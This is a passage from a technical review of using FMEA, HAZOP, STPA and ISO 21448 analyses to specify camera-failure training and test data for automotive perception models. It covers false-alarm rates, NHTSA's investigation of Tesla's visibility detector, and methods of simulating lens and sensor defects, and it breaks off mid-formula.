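Manufacturers already combine failure analysis with detectors of this kind to decide when machines need maintenance. In *DeepFMEA*, Netsch, Schöpe and colleagues (2024) propose a common data structure for such tools. Their framework uses sensors to find equipment failures, such as a misaligned shaft. If it were applied to a car's camera, the sensor itself would be the equipment. They stress that DeepFMEA is inspired by FMEA but does not implement it.

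The framework divides a machine into elements and links each one to its signals and failure modes. The entry for a failure mode includes its economic consequences and, because failures are rare, often a failure rate that experts have agreed on. Other entries describe the detection method and the recommended repair. Each incident record includes whether the tool detected the failure in advance, missed it or raised a false alarm, so users can check the detectors' performance against the failure list over time. By contrast, an ordinary FMEA worksheet has only an estimated detection rating.

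Projects usually start with monitoring, where an anomaly detector trained on normal operation can show that something is wrong but not what. To help the detector, engineers calculate "virtual sensors" from the raw signals, such as the strength of a shaft's vibration at its rotation frequency, which often rises when the shaft is misaligned. A camera team could similarly measure the contrast along the edge of the bonnet, which is always in the picture.

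In the next stage, diagnostics, a classifier identifies which failure mode has occurred. This would be useful in a car because the washer can remove mud and the heater can clear condensation, but a broken lens needs a workshop. However, a classifier needs examples of each failure mode, and Netsch and colleagues report a notable lack of incidents for the failures with the highest risk. Teams may then have to rely on thresholds that experts agree on. The detectors in DeepFMEA therefore lack data on the same failures as a model trained on failed sensor output.

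### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that looks excellent in tests may be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 is faulty. The detector catches 99 percent of faulty frames (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of healthy ones. Among 10 million frames, 100 are faulty and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or 1 percent, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

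p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f],

where p is the share of faulty frames, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. At 30 frames per second, this detector would raise a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. A car that braked each time would be unbearable and possibly dangerous.

Needless braking can also lead to a regulatory investigation. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected deceleration in the Teslas for four years and closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The investigation was not specifically about failure detectors.

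Developers can greatly reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames are independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about one in 9,300 hours of driving at 30 frames per second. The detector still catches 0.99³, or 97 percent, of lasting faults within their first three frames (a tenth of a second), and over 99.9 percent of its alarms are correct.

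However, successive frames are rarely independent. Low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If a false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the following frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.00081, and the share of correct alarms rises only to 1.2 percent. Waiting three seconds would eliminate most of these runs, but at 72 kilometres per hour the car would travel 60 metres in that time, more than its 50-metre stopping distance. The car could instead ease off the accelerator after a few frames and hand over control or stop only if the alarm continues.

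Waiting for several faulty frames also helps only with faults that last. A rate of one faulty frame in 100,000 could mean a single bad frame every 56 minutes or an hour of continuous haze once in 100,000 hours. A rule that requires three faulty frames would ignore the single frames, which seldom matter, but catch the more serious haze.

The detector can also use data about the car's surroundings. On a cold, damp morning, perhaps 1 frame in 100 comes from a clouded camera. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, 91 percent of the alarms would be correct. A threshold that depends on temperature and humidity can therefore be more useful than a fixed one.

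### Detectors need failure data too

Supporters of training on failures reply that a detector only moves the data problem to a different component. A team can set an anomaly detector's threshold using healthy data alone, for instance at the score that only 0.1 percent of healthy frames exceed. But measuring the detector's sensitivity, which is 99 percent in the example, requires tests on faulty frames with the severities and conditions that a data requirement would specify. If the tests contained only opaque lenses, the detector might score 99 percent and still miss most light haze.

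The fallback may also need such data. If a model has been trained only on camera and radar data together, switching off the camera gives it a kind of input that was not in its training data. Developers have to train it on examples without the camera or supply a separate model that uses only the radar.

Mild degradation is also too common for a system to reject all the data it affects. Cameras collect dust, drops and insects on ordinary journeys, and a car that stopped operating each time would be out of service for much of the winter. The case for rejecting data is much stronger when the lens is opaque than when it has a few specks of dirt.

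### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

A current investigation shows how these problems arise in cars on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer good enough. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the summary that closed the first stage on 18 March, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

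NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. These conditions include glare and airborne obscurants, which are forms of environmental degradation, not sensor faults. Tesla began working on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

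On the same day, the agency opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of the investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents for review. Transport Topics reported that this stage could eventually become the basis for a recall. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the March move to an engineering analysis as the latest step in the case.

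NHTSA's questions to Tesla resemble a check of data requirements. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, investigators ask for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the detector, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust each set contains. They also ask for the thresholds, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, detected cases and missed cases, and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the detector. These requests support the reply that detectors need failure data, since the regulator cannot judge this detector without knowing what data Tesla used to build and test it.

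Tesla must also describe the conditions in which the system recognises poor visibility and keeps driving, those in which it hands over to the driver, and how the severity of a condition affects that decision. It must state how long after an obstruction first appears the system recognises it, alerts the driver and hands over. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the detector miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

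Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one about false detections but not the one about datasets.

NHTSA has raised concerns but has not established a defect. Its two summaries contain no error rates for the detector, which could have missed the conditions because of too few examples, a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms, or images in which glare is hard to recognise. The case does show that handing over to a driver is a weak fallback if the alert comes just before the crash.

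### Where tolerating should end

A team can set the border by measuring the model's accuracy at increasing severities. The table below uses the condensation example, where severity is measured as the share of image contrast that remains. The detector is allowed to miss a pedestrian in at most 20 percent of frames. The miss rates are invented and apply to pedestrians 25 to 50 metres away.

| Contrast remaining | Missed by a model trained on clean images | Missed by a model trained on clean and hazy images |
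|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 85% | 10% | 6% |
| 70% | 20% | 8% |
| 55% | 38% | 12% |
| 40% | 61% | 20% |
| 25% | 88% | 55% |

The first model reaches the limit at 70 percent contrast and the second at 40 percent. Below those points, the car should not rely on the model at this distance. The failure detector measures contrast imperfectly, so the team needs a margin. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a threshold 10 points above the limit will let through only about 2 percent of frames exactly at the limit. The thresholds would be 80 percent for the first model and 50 percent for the second.

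Suppose a car drives 400 hours a year, and the contrast is below 95 percent for 10 percent of that time, below 80 percent for 4 percent and below 50 percent for 0.3 percent. Refusing every degraded frame would make the function unavailable for 40 hours a year. With thresholds based on the two curves, it would be unavailable for 16 hours with the model trained on clean images and a little over one hour with the model also trained on haze. Training on failures therefore makes refusals less frequent, but the car still needs a detector.

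A curve based on average accuracy can still put the border in the wrong place. The model might miss only 12 percent of pedestrians at 55 percent contrast but most of those in dark clothing at night. The team needs separate curves for the conditions that matter, and the detector has to apply the strictest border that fits the current situation. It also matters what a mistake costs. If e(x) is the probability of an error at severity x, refusing is the better choice when

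e(x) · cost of an error > cost of refusing.

At low speed in a car park, stopping does little harm, so the car can stop early. On a motorway, stopping and carrying on are both more dangerous, and slowing down may be better than either.

The car can also report a fault while still using the data, which addresses the worry about hidden faults. In the example, the detector could request a camera check whenever the contrast stays below 95 percent for several dry journeys, while the model keeps working at contrasts down to 50 percent. The worn seal would then be repaired before the lens becomes opaque.

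The Florence researchers' plan to put a failure detector in front of their augmented network would combine tolerating some failures and refusing others in the same way. The detector and network need to be tested together, because retraining the network changes which failures it can tolerate, and a threshold chosen for the old version may be too strict or too lenient for the new one. A change to the camera can also make the old threshold unsuitable. Tesla has said that its new method of processing the camera signal, called direct photon counting, eliminates degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked whether the company adjusted the detector's thresholds as a result.

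## The view that FMEA misses too much to define the data

A team needs a list of sensor failures whether it trains its model on them or builds a detector to reject them. Critics of FMEA think it leaves dangerous inputs off that list. An FMEA table takes one failure of one part at a time, so it has no obvious row for dangerous inputs that come from a camera with no fault or from several slight faults at once.

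### What a table of single failures leaves out

Combinations of failures are the easiest gap to see. Suppose a worn seal causes light haze that leaves 80 percent of the image contrast, and spray from a lorry leaves 60 percent. In the condensation example, the detector must work normally at 25 to 50 metres with either effect alone. If the two effects multiply, only 48 percent of the contrast remains, and normal output is no longer required under the response table. A dataset built row by row could contain thousands of images of each effect but none of the two together. The 26 camera failures that Ceccarelli and Secci listed form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three, and an FMEA worksheet does not show which of them matter.

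Harm can also come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes how the software repeatedly reclassified her in the last seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time. As a result, it predicted at one point that she would travel along the turning lanes and not across the road. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even the most thorough analysis of the car's cameras would not have uncovered this sequence.

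Environmental degradation is a further gap when the team limits the FMEA to faults, because glare and airborne dust then have no row.

Finally, some inputs mislead a model but not a person. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which the moon appears as an amber traffic light. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this problem into a testable requirement: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. They asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and noise. They measured each alteration as

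Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF is an established score of how much visual information survives, with 1 for no loss. If the change is invisible or improves the image, Δ is 0. For frost, people's accuracy held up to Δ = 0.84, so a model should be at least as accurate on frosted images within that range as on the originals. When Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers in this way, they found weaknesses that existing tests had missed.

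This method sets a limit on the severity scale that stays the same when developers improve the model. But human perception is a limited standard, because the participants looked at single pictures, and a driver's failure to see a pedestrian through haze doesn't justify the same failure in a car.

An FMEA can list some of these alterations without indicating how much they matter, as Ceccarelli and Secci's experiment with the missing Bayer filter showed.

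### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with deviations from a system's intended behaviour, whereas FMEA starts with the ways its components can fail. Chemical engineers developed HAZOP to examine flows through pipes, using guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to prompt questions about what could go wrong. Molloy and McDermid apply the guide words to the information that a perception system sends to the part of the car that makes decisions. They dropped "before" and "after", which concern order, and added "intermittent", because perception systems in use have identified an object, missed it and then identified it again.

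The table applies six of their ten guide words to a front camera. The first four deviations are errors they describe, and the second comes from an aircraft taxiing system. The data in the last column is invented.

| Guide word | Deviation | Examples to add to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Not | No lane markings recognised | Worn or snow-covered markings, through clean and hazy lenses |
| More | Joints in concrete taken for painted lines | Joints and repair seams, labelled as not being markings |
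| As well as | A cloud taken for a crossing truck | Unusual skies above empty roads |
| Other than | The moon taken for a traffic light | The moon and street lamps near junctions |
| Late | Pedestrian recognised too late to brake | Continuous sequences that begin at long range |
| Intermittent | Pedestrian found, lost and found again | Sequences in which spray comes and goes |

Most of these examples can occur without a broken part. The "late" and "intermittent" rows also require sequences of images, which a team could easily overlook if its FMEA described each failure by its effect on a single image.

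The team then looks for the causes of each deviation. In Molloy and McDermid's analysis of a lane-centring function, the causes of intermittent lane recognition include a malfunctioning camera, wrong interpretation of its data and surroundings that obscure the markings. One row of the analysis covers problems that a company might otherwise divide among its hardware, machine-learning and road-testing teams. If "malfunctioning camera" appears as a cause, the hardware team can check which FMEA rows list failures that could produce the deviation. If no row does, the FMEA may have a gap.

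Molloy and McDermid expect the analysis to influence the choice of training data. They recommend more scenes with few straight lines and right angles, because networks can develop geometric illusions similar to people's. An FMEA of the camera would not lead to this recommendation. However, they did not train a network to see whether such scenes help, and their worked tables list causes but not the requirements that follow from them.

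Their analysis also takes one type of sensor at a time and leaves common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several functions, to future work, so HAZOP as they present it does little to address combinations of failures. Nearly every row of their lane-centring tables also contains the phrase "Incorrect interpretation of camera data", which is not specific enough on its own to build a dataset from.

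CV-HAZOP, an earlier catalogue for computer vision, is much more detailed. It applies guide words to the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the objects, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. From its 1,470 entries, Hu and colleagues kept 954 that can be represented by changing a single image. They removed entries about time or several cameras, which a car with several cameras would also need.

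*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends the catalogue as a basis for judging how thorough test data is, and stresses that teams have to add difficult samples on purpose. However, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that systematic coverage leads to a combinatorial explosion. A catalogue of 954 entries, for example, has 454,581 possible pairs.

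### STPA and unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm to be avoided. The team draws the control loops that could cause or prevent that harm, such as the one in which a controller receives information from the camera and commands the brakes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how to check each command by asking whether a hazard could arise if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. The team then works out why the hazardous cases might happen and revises the controls.

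Suppose a car is braking for a pedestrian crossing ahead when it detects mud on its front camera and sprays the lens. Water covers the image for half a second. The detector loses the pedestrian and the controller releases the brakes too early. At 72 kilometres per hour, the car covers 10 metres before the picture clears. The mud detector, washer, camera and brakes all worked as designed, so an FMEA has no failure to start from.

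To cover this scenario, the dataset needs recordings that continue through the wash cycle, with pedestrians in view and labels from a second camera. The controller may also need to keep braking briefly after a pedestrian disappears from the image. STPA allows for remedies other than data, which is helpful when a few lines of conventional software would solve the problem more reliably.

A fault-based analysis can miss a serious hazard, as a case from Qualcomm shows. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception system wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. Because the driver remains responsible, the Qualcomm team put this function in the ISO 26262 class below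 level A, where no special safety measures are required. Their ISO 21448 analysis, however, found a hazard that could severely injure people. They traced its causes with a tree diagram rather than STPA, but in STPA terms the unsafe command is to permit hands-off driving when the road is unsuitable. The front camera's dataset would then need roads that narrowly fail the conditions, such as a motorway with temporary markings.

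Getting from such a scenario to a dataset takes further work. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 survey, found that most studies model the system in operation. But it locates the root causes of a model's failures partly in data management, the model's architecture and its training. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for a whole vehicle but prefer guide words for sensing, where information flows through a chain of processing steps. They have also found STPA limited when driver and car share control.

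### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 addresses hazards in a system that has no faults. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, illustrate its causal chain with an unfamiliar road sign that tells drivers to stop. The sign is the triggering condition. It activates an insufficiency, here the network's lack of training on similar signs. The network gives a wrong output, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but no hazard follows.

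According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), a triggering condition becomes a test scenario when the team places it in a driving situation. For the front camera, the condition could be low sun and the situation could be a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The data must contain both together, because low sun over an empty road only tests for false alarms.

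Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch also point out that different triggers can cause the same wrong output and need different remedies. Low sun may require more images or another sensor, while a deliberately misleading sticker on a stop sign may require training on manipulated images. A dataset label that records only "pedestrian missed" would leave out the trigger.

The lists of triggers and faults also overlap. Abrecht and colleagues note that ageing changes the data a sensor delivers. A lens with fine scratches may give a good picture at noon but scatter light from a low sun across half the image. If the hardware team tests scratched lenses in ordinary light and the data team tests low sun with new cameras, neither will find the problem. Pairing each output effect in the FMEA with each triggering condition would include it.

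ISO 21448 also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Simulation can help find these scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates layouts with obstacles, clutter and narrow passages and flags those in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The tool varies the layout but not the camera image, so it would not reveal that haze makes a particular layout dangerous.

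### Edge cases and corner cases in aviation

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, aviation researchers Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe the operating domain by ranges of parameters and divide the data by its position within those ranges. They developed this method as a basis for a standard that industry committees were then drafting.

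Nominal data lies inside the domain, and an edge case has exactly one parameter at an extreme. Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case inconsistently, once as having at least one extreme value and once as having two or more, but only the second definition distinguishes it from an edge case. A corner case can also be infeasible, as in their example of a take-off model whose domain covers altitudes up to 15,000 feet and speeds from zero. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is at a corner of this domain, but no airport has a runway that high.

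Suppose the front camera's domain covers contrast from 50 to 100 percent, light from 1 to 100,000 lux and pedestrians at 10 to 75 metres. Fifty percent contrast in ordinary daylight with a pedestrian at 40 metres is an edge case, because only contrast is at an extreme. Fifty percent contrast at 1 lux with a pedestrian at 75 metres is a corner case, because all three parameters are at an extreme. Three ranges give 6 kinds of edge case and 20 kinds of corner case, 12 with two extremes and 8 with three. Including corner cases directly addresses the neglect of combinations, but the most difficult conditions may not be at a corner. A detector may do worse at dusk than at night if the headlights are still off.

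The parameters also include the health of the system, which specifies whether it must keep working when sensors fail. Hazy images belong in the training data if the model's domain includes a hazy lens. If the domain covers only healthy cameras, hazy images are outliers, which Kaakai and colleagues want to exclude from training and route to another part of the system. The domain description thus makes the choice between tolerating and rejecting failures explicit.

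Two further categories, inliers and novelty, are harder to handle. An inlier is data that an error has moved into the domain, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet that a scaling mistake turns into 2,000. Novelty is data that appears to lie inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter. Suppose a team measures haze by contrast alone and trains on images hazed by condensation. An image with 60 percent contrast taken through a scratched lens seems to be covered, but the scratches turn headlights into long streaks that are absent from the training data. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect novelty, because if engineers knew which property to measure, they would already have made it a parameter. An FMEA that lists scratches and condensation separately could supply the missing parameter.

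### An FMEA of the development process

In 2025 Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, proposed applying FMEA to the process that produces a machine learning model, much as a car maker applies it to an assembly line. This is easy to confuse with applying FMEA to sensors. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the process into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. The failures it lists include missing values that developers handle badly, test sets that do not represent real use and outdated training data. A mislabelled image would be a failure in this analysis even if the camera that took it worked perfectly.

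If a team forgot condensation, the omission would appear in step 1 as "incomplete or insufficient data requested" and in step 2 as insufficient data collected. The suggested remedies include a clear problem definition, advice from specialists and sampling that covers rare events. A reviewer would learn that something might be missing, but not that it was condensation. The team could make the row useful by entering "nobody compared the request with the camera FMEA" as a cause and adding that comparison as a control.

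Step 4, which checks the data, could even work against the requirement. Schmitt and colleagues treat dust and moisture on a lens as defects to detect by comparing readings with a clean baseline and to prevent by automatic cleaning. That is sensible for ordinary recordings, but the process FMEA would need a separate row for mistakenly deleting images that are hazy on purpose.

The template is freely available, and demonstrating its benefits is left to future work. It would also work with a HAZOP or any other source of requirements, since it deals with whether the team carries out its plan, whatever the plan contains.

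### Collecting troublesome cases from vehicles in service

A company can wait for its vehicles to encounter troublesome inputs instead of predicting them. Software identifies cases in which the deployed model was probably wrong, annotators relabel them, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the vehicles. In their paper on dataset safety, Abbaspour and colleagues call this cycle a data flywheel. As an example of its scale, they cite over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data at Tesla by early 2026. At Waymo, a separate model flags poor driving in records of more than 100 million autonomous miles.

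The strongest argument for recording on real roads is that it captures details nobody would think to specify. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a written description of the operating domain can only be coarse, because the possibilities at the pixel level are practically infinite. They recommend recording in varied real conditions to capture what the description omits. A fleet would sooner or later photograph the moon beside a junction, even if nobody had listed that case.

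However, a fleet can't supply data on failures that haven't happened yet. If a camera seal wears out after five years, a new car model will produce no examples of the resulting haze for most of that time, but the hardware team can list the worn seal in the FMEA before the first car leaves the factory. If developers wait for field data, the first example of a dangerous failure may come from a crash.

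Case selection creates another blind spot. In the earlier fleet example, 40 cameras failed dangerously each year and the built-in checks missed 4. If the same checks decide which recordings the cars send back, the developers will receive images from the other 36. A model that misses a pedestrian gives no signal that it has done so, so the developers will have no examples of the 4 failures they most need unless something else, such as sudden braking by the driver, triggers an upload.

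Developers could use failure analysis here to decide what to search for. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling fleet recordings by 21 driving behaviours and by the conditions of each drive, then calculating which combinations are missing. The paper leaves this use to future work. A team could add the state of the lens to the conditions and search old recordings for haze, including recordings the cars did not flag.

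### The reply from existing failure analysis

Defenders of FMEA can accept many of these examples and still object that a trained model fails in an ordinary way. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) distinguish faults from failure modes. Machine learning has its own faults, such as an unsuitable network structure or a poor training set, but these can only raise the error rate. The resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, as in most conventional software. Salay and colleagues conclude that the failure analysis in ISO 26262 still applies.

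The argument is sound within limits. An engineer can trace the consequences of a missed pedestrian without knowing whether a neural network or handwritten code missed her. But a data team needs to know which inputs cause the error, and "an incorrect output for some input" doesn't narrow them down. Salay and colleagues do not claim that it does. They call a training set necessarily incomplete and ask for specifications and coverage measures to improve it. For the most safety-critical functions, they doubt that better training data alone can make the error rate acceptable, so they also require fault tolerance, such as redundant models trained on different data. Salay and Czarnecki later worked with Hu on the human-vision requirement, which draws on the HAZOP catalogue, so they evidently saw no conflict between the methods.

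Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take a similar position. They keep FMEA but extend it to failures in data, at interfaces, in the operating environment and in human organisations. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed on its own. An FMEA can include this chain once somebody has thought of it. Their paper is a perspective on AI systems in general, and they do not test whether an extended FMEA finds more camera problems than an ordinary one.

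### Which gaps a better FMEA would close

Some omissions come from a narrow scope, and others remain however carefully the team fills in the table.

| Omission | Inherent in FMEA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, fog and rain | No | The team can include them; Ceccarelli and Secci's list has flare and rain |
| Late or intermittent output | No | Both can be failure modes of the camera's function |
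| Combinations of known failures | Largely | The team can add rows for a few, but the method does not show which to choose |
| Harm from parts that work as designed | Yes | No failure exists to begin a row |
| Inputs that mislead only the model | Yes | They depend on what the model has learned and can change when developers retrain it |
| Failures nobody has thought of | Yes | HAZOP and STPA share this limit |

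It is debatable whether FMEA misses hazards that arise when every part works, because a broad enough definition of failure could include the badly timed lens wash. The team could record "washer covers the lens during braking" as a failure mode of the whole car, and it matters little which table lists the scenario once the team has found it. But the team would first have to think of the scenario, and STPA's questions about commands are better at prompting it than a list of parts.

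None of the alternatives replaces the camera FMEA. A HAZOP can establish that intermittent detection is dangerous, and STPA can show that the brakes must not release too soon. Neither shows that a failed heater and a worn seal both produce haze, or how dense the haze gets and how long it lasts. A data team still has to get those details from engineers who know how the camera is built and how it fails.

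## Whether simulated failures prepare a model for real and unlisted ones

The three views differ partly because three factual questions are still open: whether simulated failures resemble real ones closely enough to train and test on, whether a model trained on the listed failures also handles others, and whether a team can obtain enough examples of rare failures. The first two questions come before the third, since more unrealistic examples would not help.

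If simulated haze differs too much from real haze, a data requirement that can be met with simulated haze achieves little, and a failure detector tested on the same haze is no more trustworthy. If training on listed failures also helps with unlisted ones, the omissions in an FMEA matter less than its critics fear.

### Five ways to produce failure data

A team can produce a failure by altering the camera's finished image or the raw sensor data before the image signal processor processes it. It can also model the physics of the failure, use a sensor that is actually dirty or damaged, or use a generative model.

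| Method | What it gets wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay on a finished image | Ignores the camera's processing and usually the light in the scene | Very little; the labels of the clean image still apply |
| Alteration of raw data | Leaves out the camera's own reactions, such as a longer exposure | Storage of raw recordings and access to the camera's processing |
| Physical model of the light, lens or sensor | Leaves out whatever the equations leave out | Measurements and specialist work for each camera model |
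| Soiled or damaged sensor | Adds artefacts of the test set-up; artificial damage may differ from ageing | Hardware, laboratory time and labels from a second sensor |
| Generative model | May change the scene; severity is hard to measure | Real examples of the failure, training and checking |

Overlays became common because they are cheap and repeatable. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set in which software applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to finished photographs. The Florence training study worked in a similar way. For lens scratches, *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) blends a picture of scratches S into the camera image I:

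I′ = (1 − α)·I + α·S,

where α is the opacity of the scratch picture at each pixel. If the image has a brightness of 100, the scratch 220 and α is 0.6, the result is 40 + 132 = 172. The scratch picture is equally bright at noon and at midnight. A real scratch scatters whatever light reaches it, so it may be almost invisible on a dark road and then flare up in front of oncoming headlights. It also lies too close to the lens for the camera to focus on it, and tends to produce a soft smear where the overlay has thin lines.

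The main advantage of simulation is that the software's settings provide the labels. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) covers twelve kinds of camera degradation and derives the presence, severity and location of each from those settings. Real recordings rarely come with an exact severity, and they may contain several effects at once.

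*RAW-Adapter* (2025), a paper on computer vision with raw images, makes the alterations earlier, in the raw data. Its test collection, RAW-Bench, has 17 corruptions, including an ageing image sensor with black lines and white dots. Raw data is bulky. A camera with 8 million pixels and 12 bits per pixel produces 12 megabytes per frame, or about 1.3 terabytes per hour at 30 frames per second. Developers who have only finished images can work backwards, as in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022). Its software reverses the colour correction and white balance, restores the mosaic of single-colour readings and runs the camera's processing again. It cannot recover detail that the first round of processing discarded.

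Physical models are most familiar for fog. RAW-Bench uses the standard equation

y = x·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where x is the clear image, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. If β is 0.03 per metre, 47 percent of the light from an object at 25 metres gets through, but only 11 percent from one at 75 metres. The software needs a distance for every pixel, and RAW-Bench gets it from a network that estimates distance from a single image, so that network's errors end up in the fog. According to *M3D-Stereo* (2026), rendered images often omit light that scatters several times, absorption that depends on colour, uneven lighting and the noise of the device. For condensation, a team could keep t the same at all distances, which would give an even haze but no glow around headlights.

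A generative model can learn such details from examples. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), which the car-parts supplier Valeo supported, describes two ways to add dirt to images from a car's fisheye cameras. In one, a network generates the dirt, a second step outlines it and a third combines it with the driving image. The other does all of this in a single network. Both can produce new patterns indefinitely, whereas the Florence study had 36 pictures of dirt. But a generator learns from photographs of dirty lenses, so it is little help with a failure nobody has photographed.

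### What the camera's processing does to a defect

A defect in the lens or image sensor passes through the image signal processor before it reaches the model, and it can look quite different afterwards. An overlay that turns one pixel black therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of a dead receiver on the image sensor. Suppose a camera photographs an evenly grey wall, and every receiver reads 100 except a dead one behind a green filter, which reads 0. The processor estimates that pixel's red and blue from its neighbours, so the pixel comes out magenta (red 100, green 0, blue 100). If the processor uses simple averages, the four adjacent pixels each take a quarter of their green value from the dead receiver, so their green drops to 75. Noise reduction may then smooth the spot away, and compression may smear anything that remains over a block of pixels.

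The camera's processing changes noise in a similar way. The noise starts out independent at each receiver, with a standard deviation of, say, 12. If noise reduction replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, the standard deviation falls to 12/√9 = 4, and neighbouring pixels share much of their noise, so the fine grain becomes soft blotches. A developer who adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the finished image matches the strength of this noise but not its texture. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) avoids this by adding the noise to raw data and then applying the camera's processing.

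The order also matters when simulating darkness. If a receiver collects 400 photons, the count varies randomly by about √400 = 20, or 5 percent. With a quarter of the light, it collects 100 photons and the count varies by about 10, or 10 percent. Darkening a finished image in software reduces the signal and the noise together, so the noise stays at 5 percent of the signal. RAW-Bench instead cuts the raw signal to between 5 and 40 percent of its original level and adds noise that depends on the remaining light.

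Once the processor has turned a headlight pure white, darkening the image only makes it flat grey, whereas a real camera at a shorter exposure might show the shape of the lamp. *Unified RAW Image Exposure Correction and Restoration via Linear Illumination* (2026) compares raw and finished images by training a network to correct bad exposure. The results had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the correct image) of 29.62 decibels with raw input and 28.35 with finished images. Even in raw data, detail cannot be recovered where the light has saturated all the colour channels. *R³* (2025) also argues for using raw data to remove rain from images, because a network that works on finished images has to separate the rain from processing effects that vary with the scene and the camera. Both results concern image restoration, so they show that processing destroys information, but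 not how much a detector would gain from training on failures in raw data.

Even edits to raw data miss some effects of a failure, because a camera reacts to its own defects. If mud covers half the lens, the automatic exposure may keep the shutter open longer, which blurs passing cars. Software that edits a recording from a clean lens cannot change the exposure time, so developers will see this effect only if they put mud on a camera.

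### Whether artificial corruptions predict real performance

For years researchers measured robustness mainly with artificial corruptions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked how far such results carry over to unaltered photographs, using 204 image classifiers and 213 test conditions. A better classifier tends to do better on every test, so they first subtracted the part of a score that ordinary accuracy would predict:

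ρ = a₂ − β(a₁).

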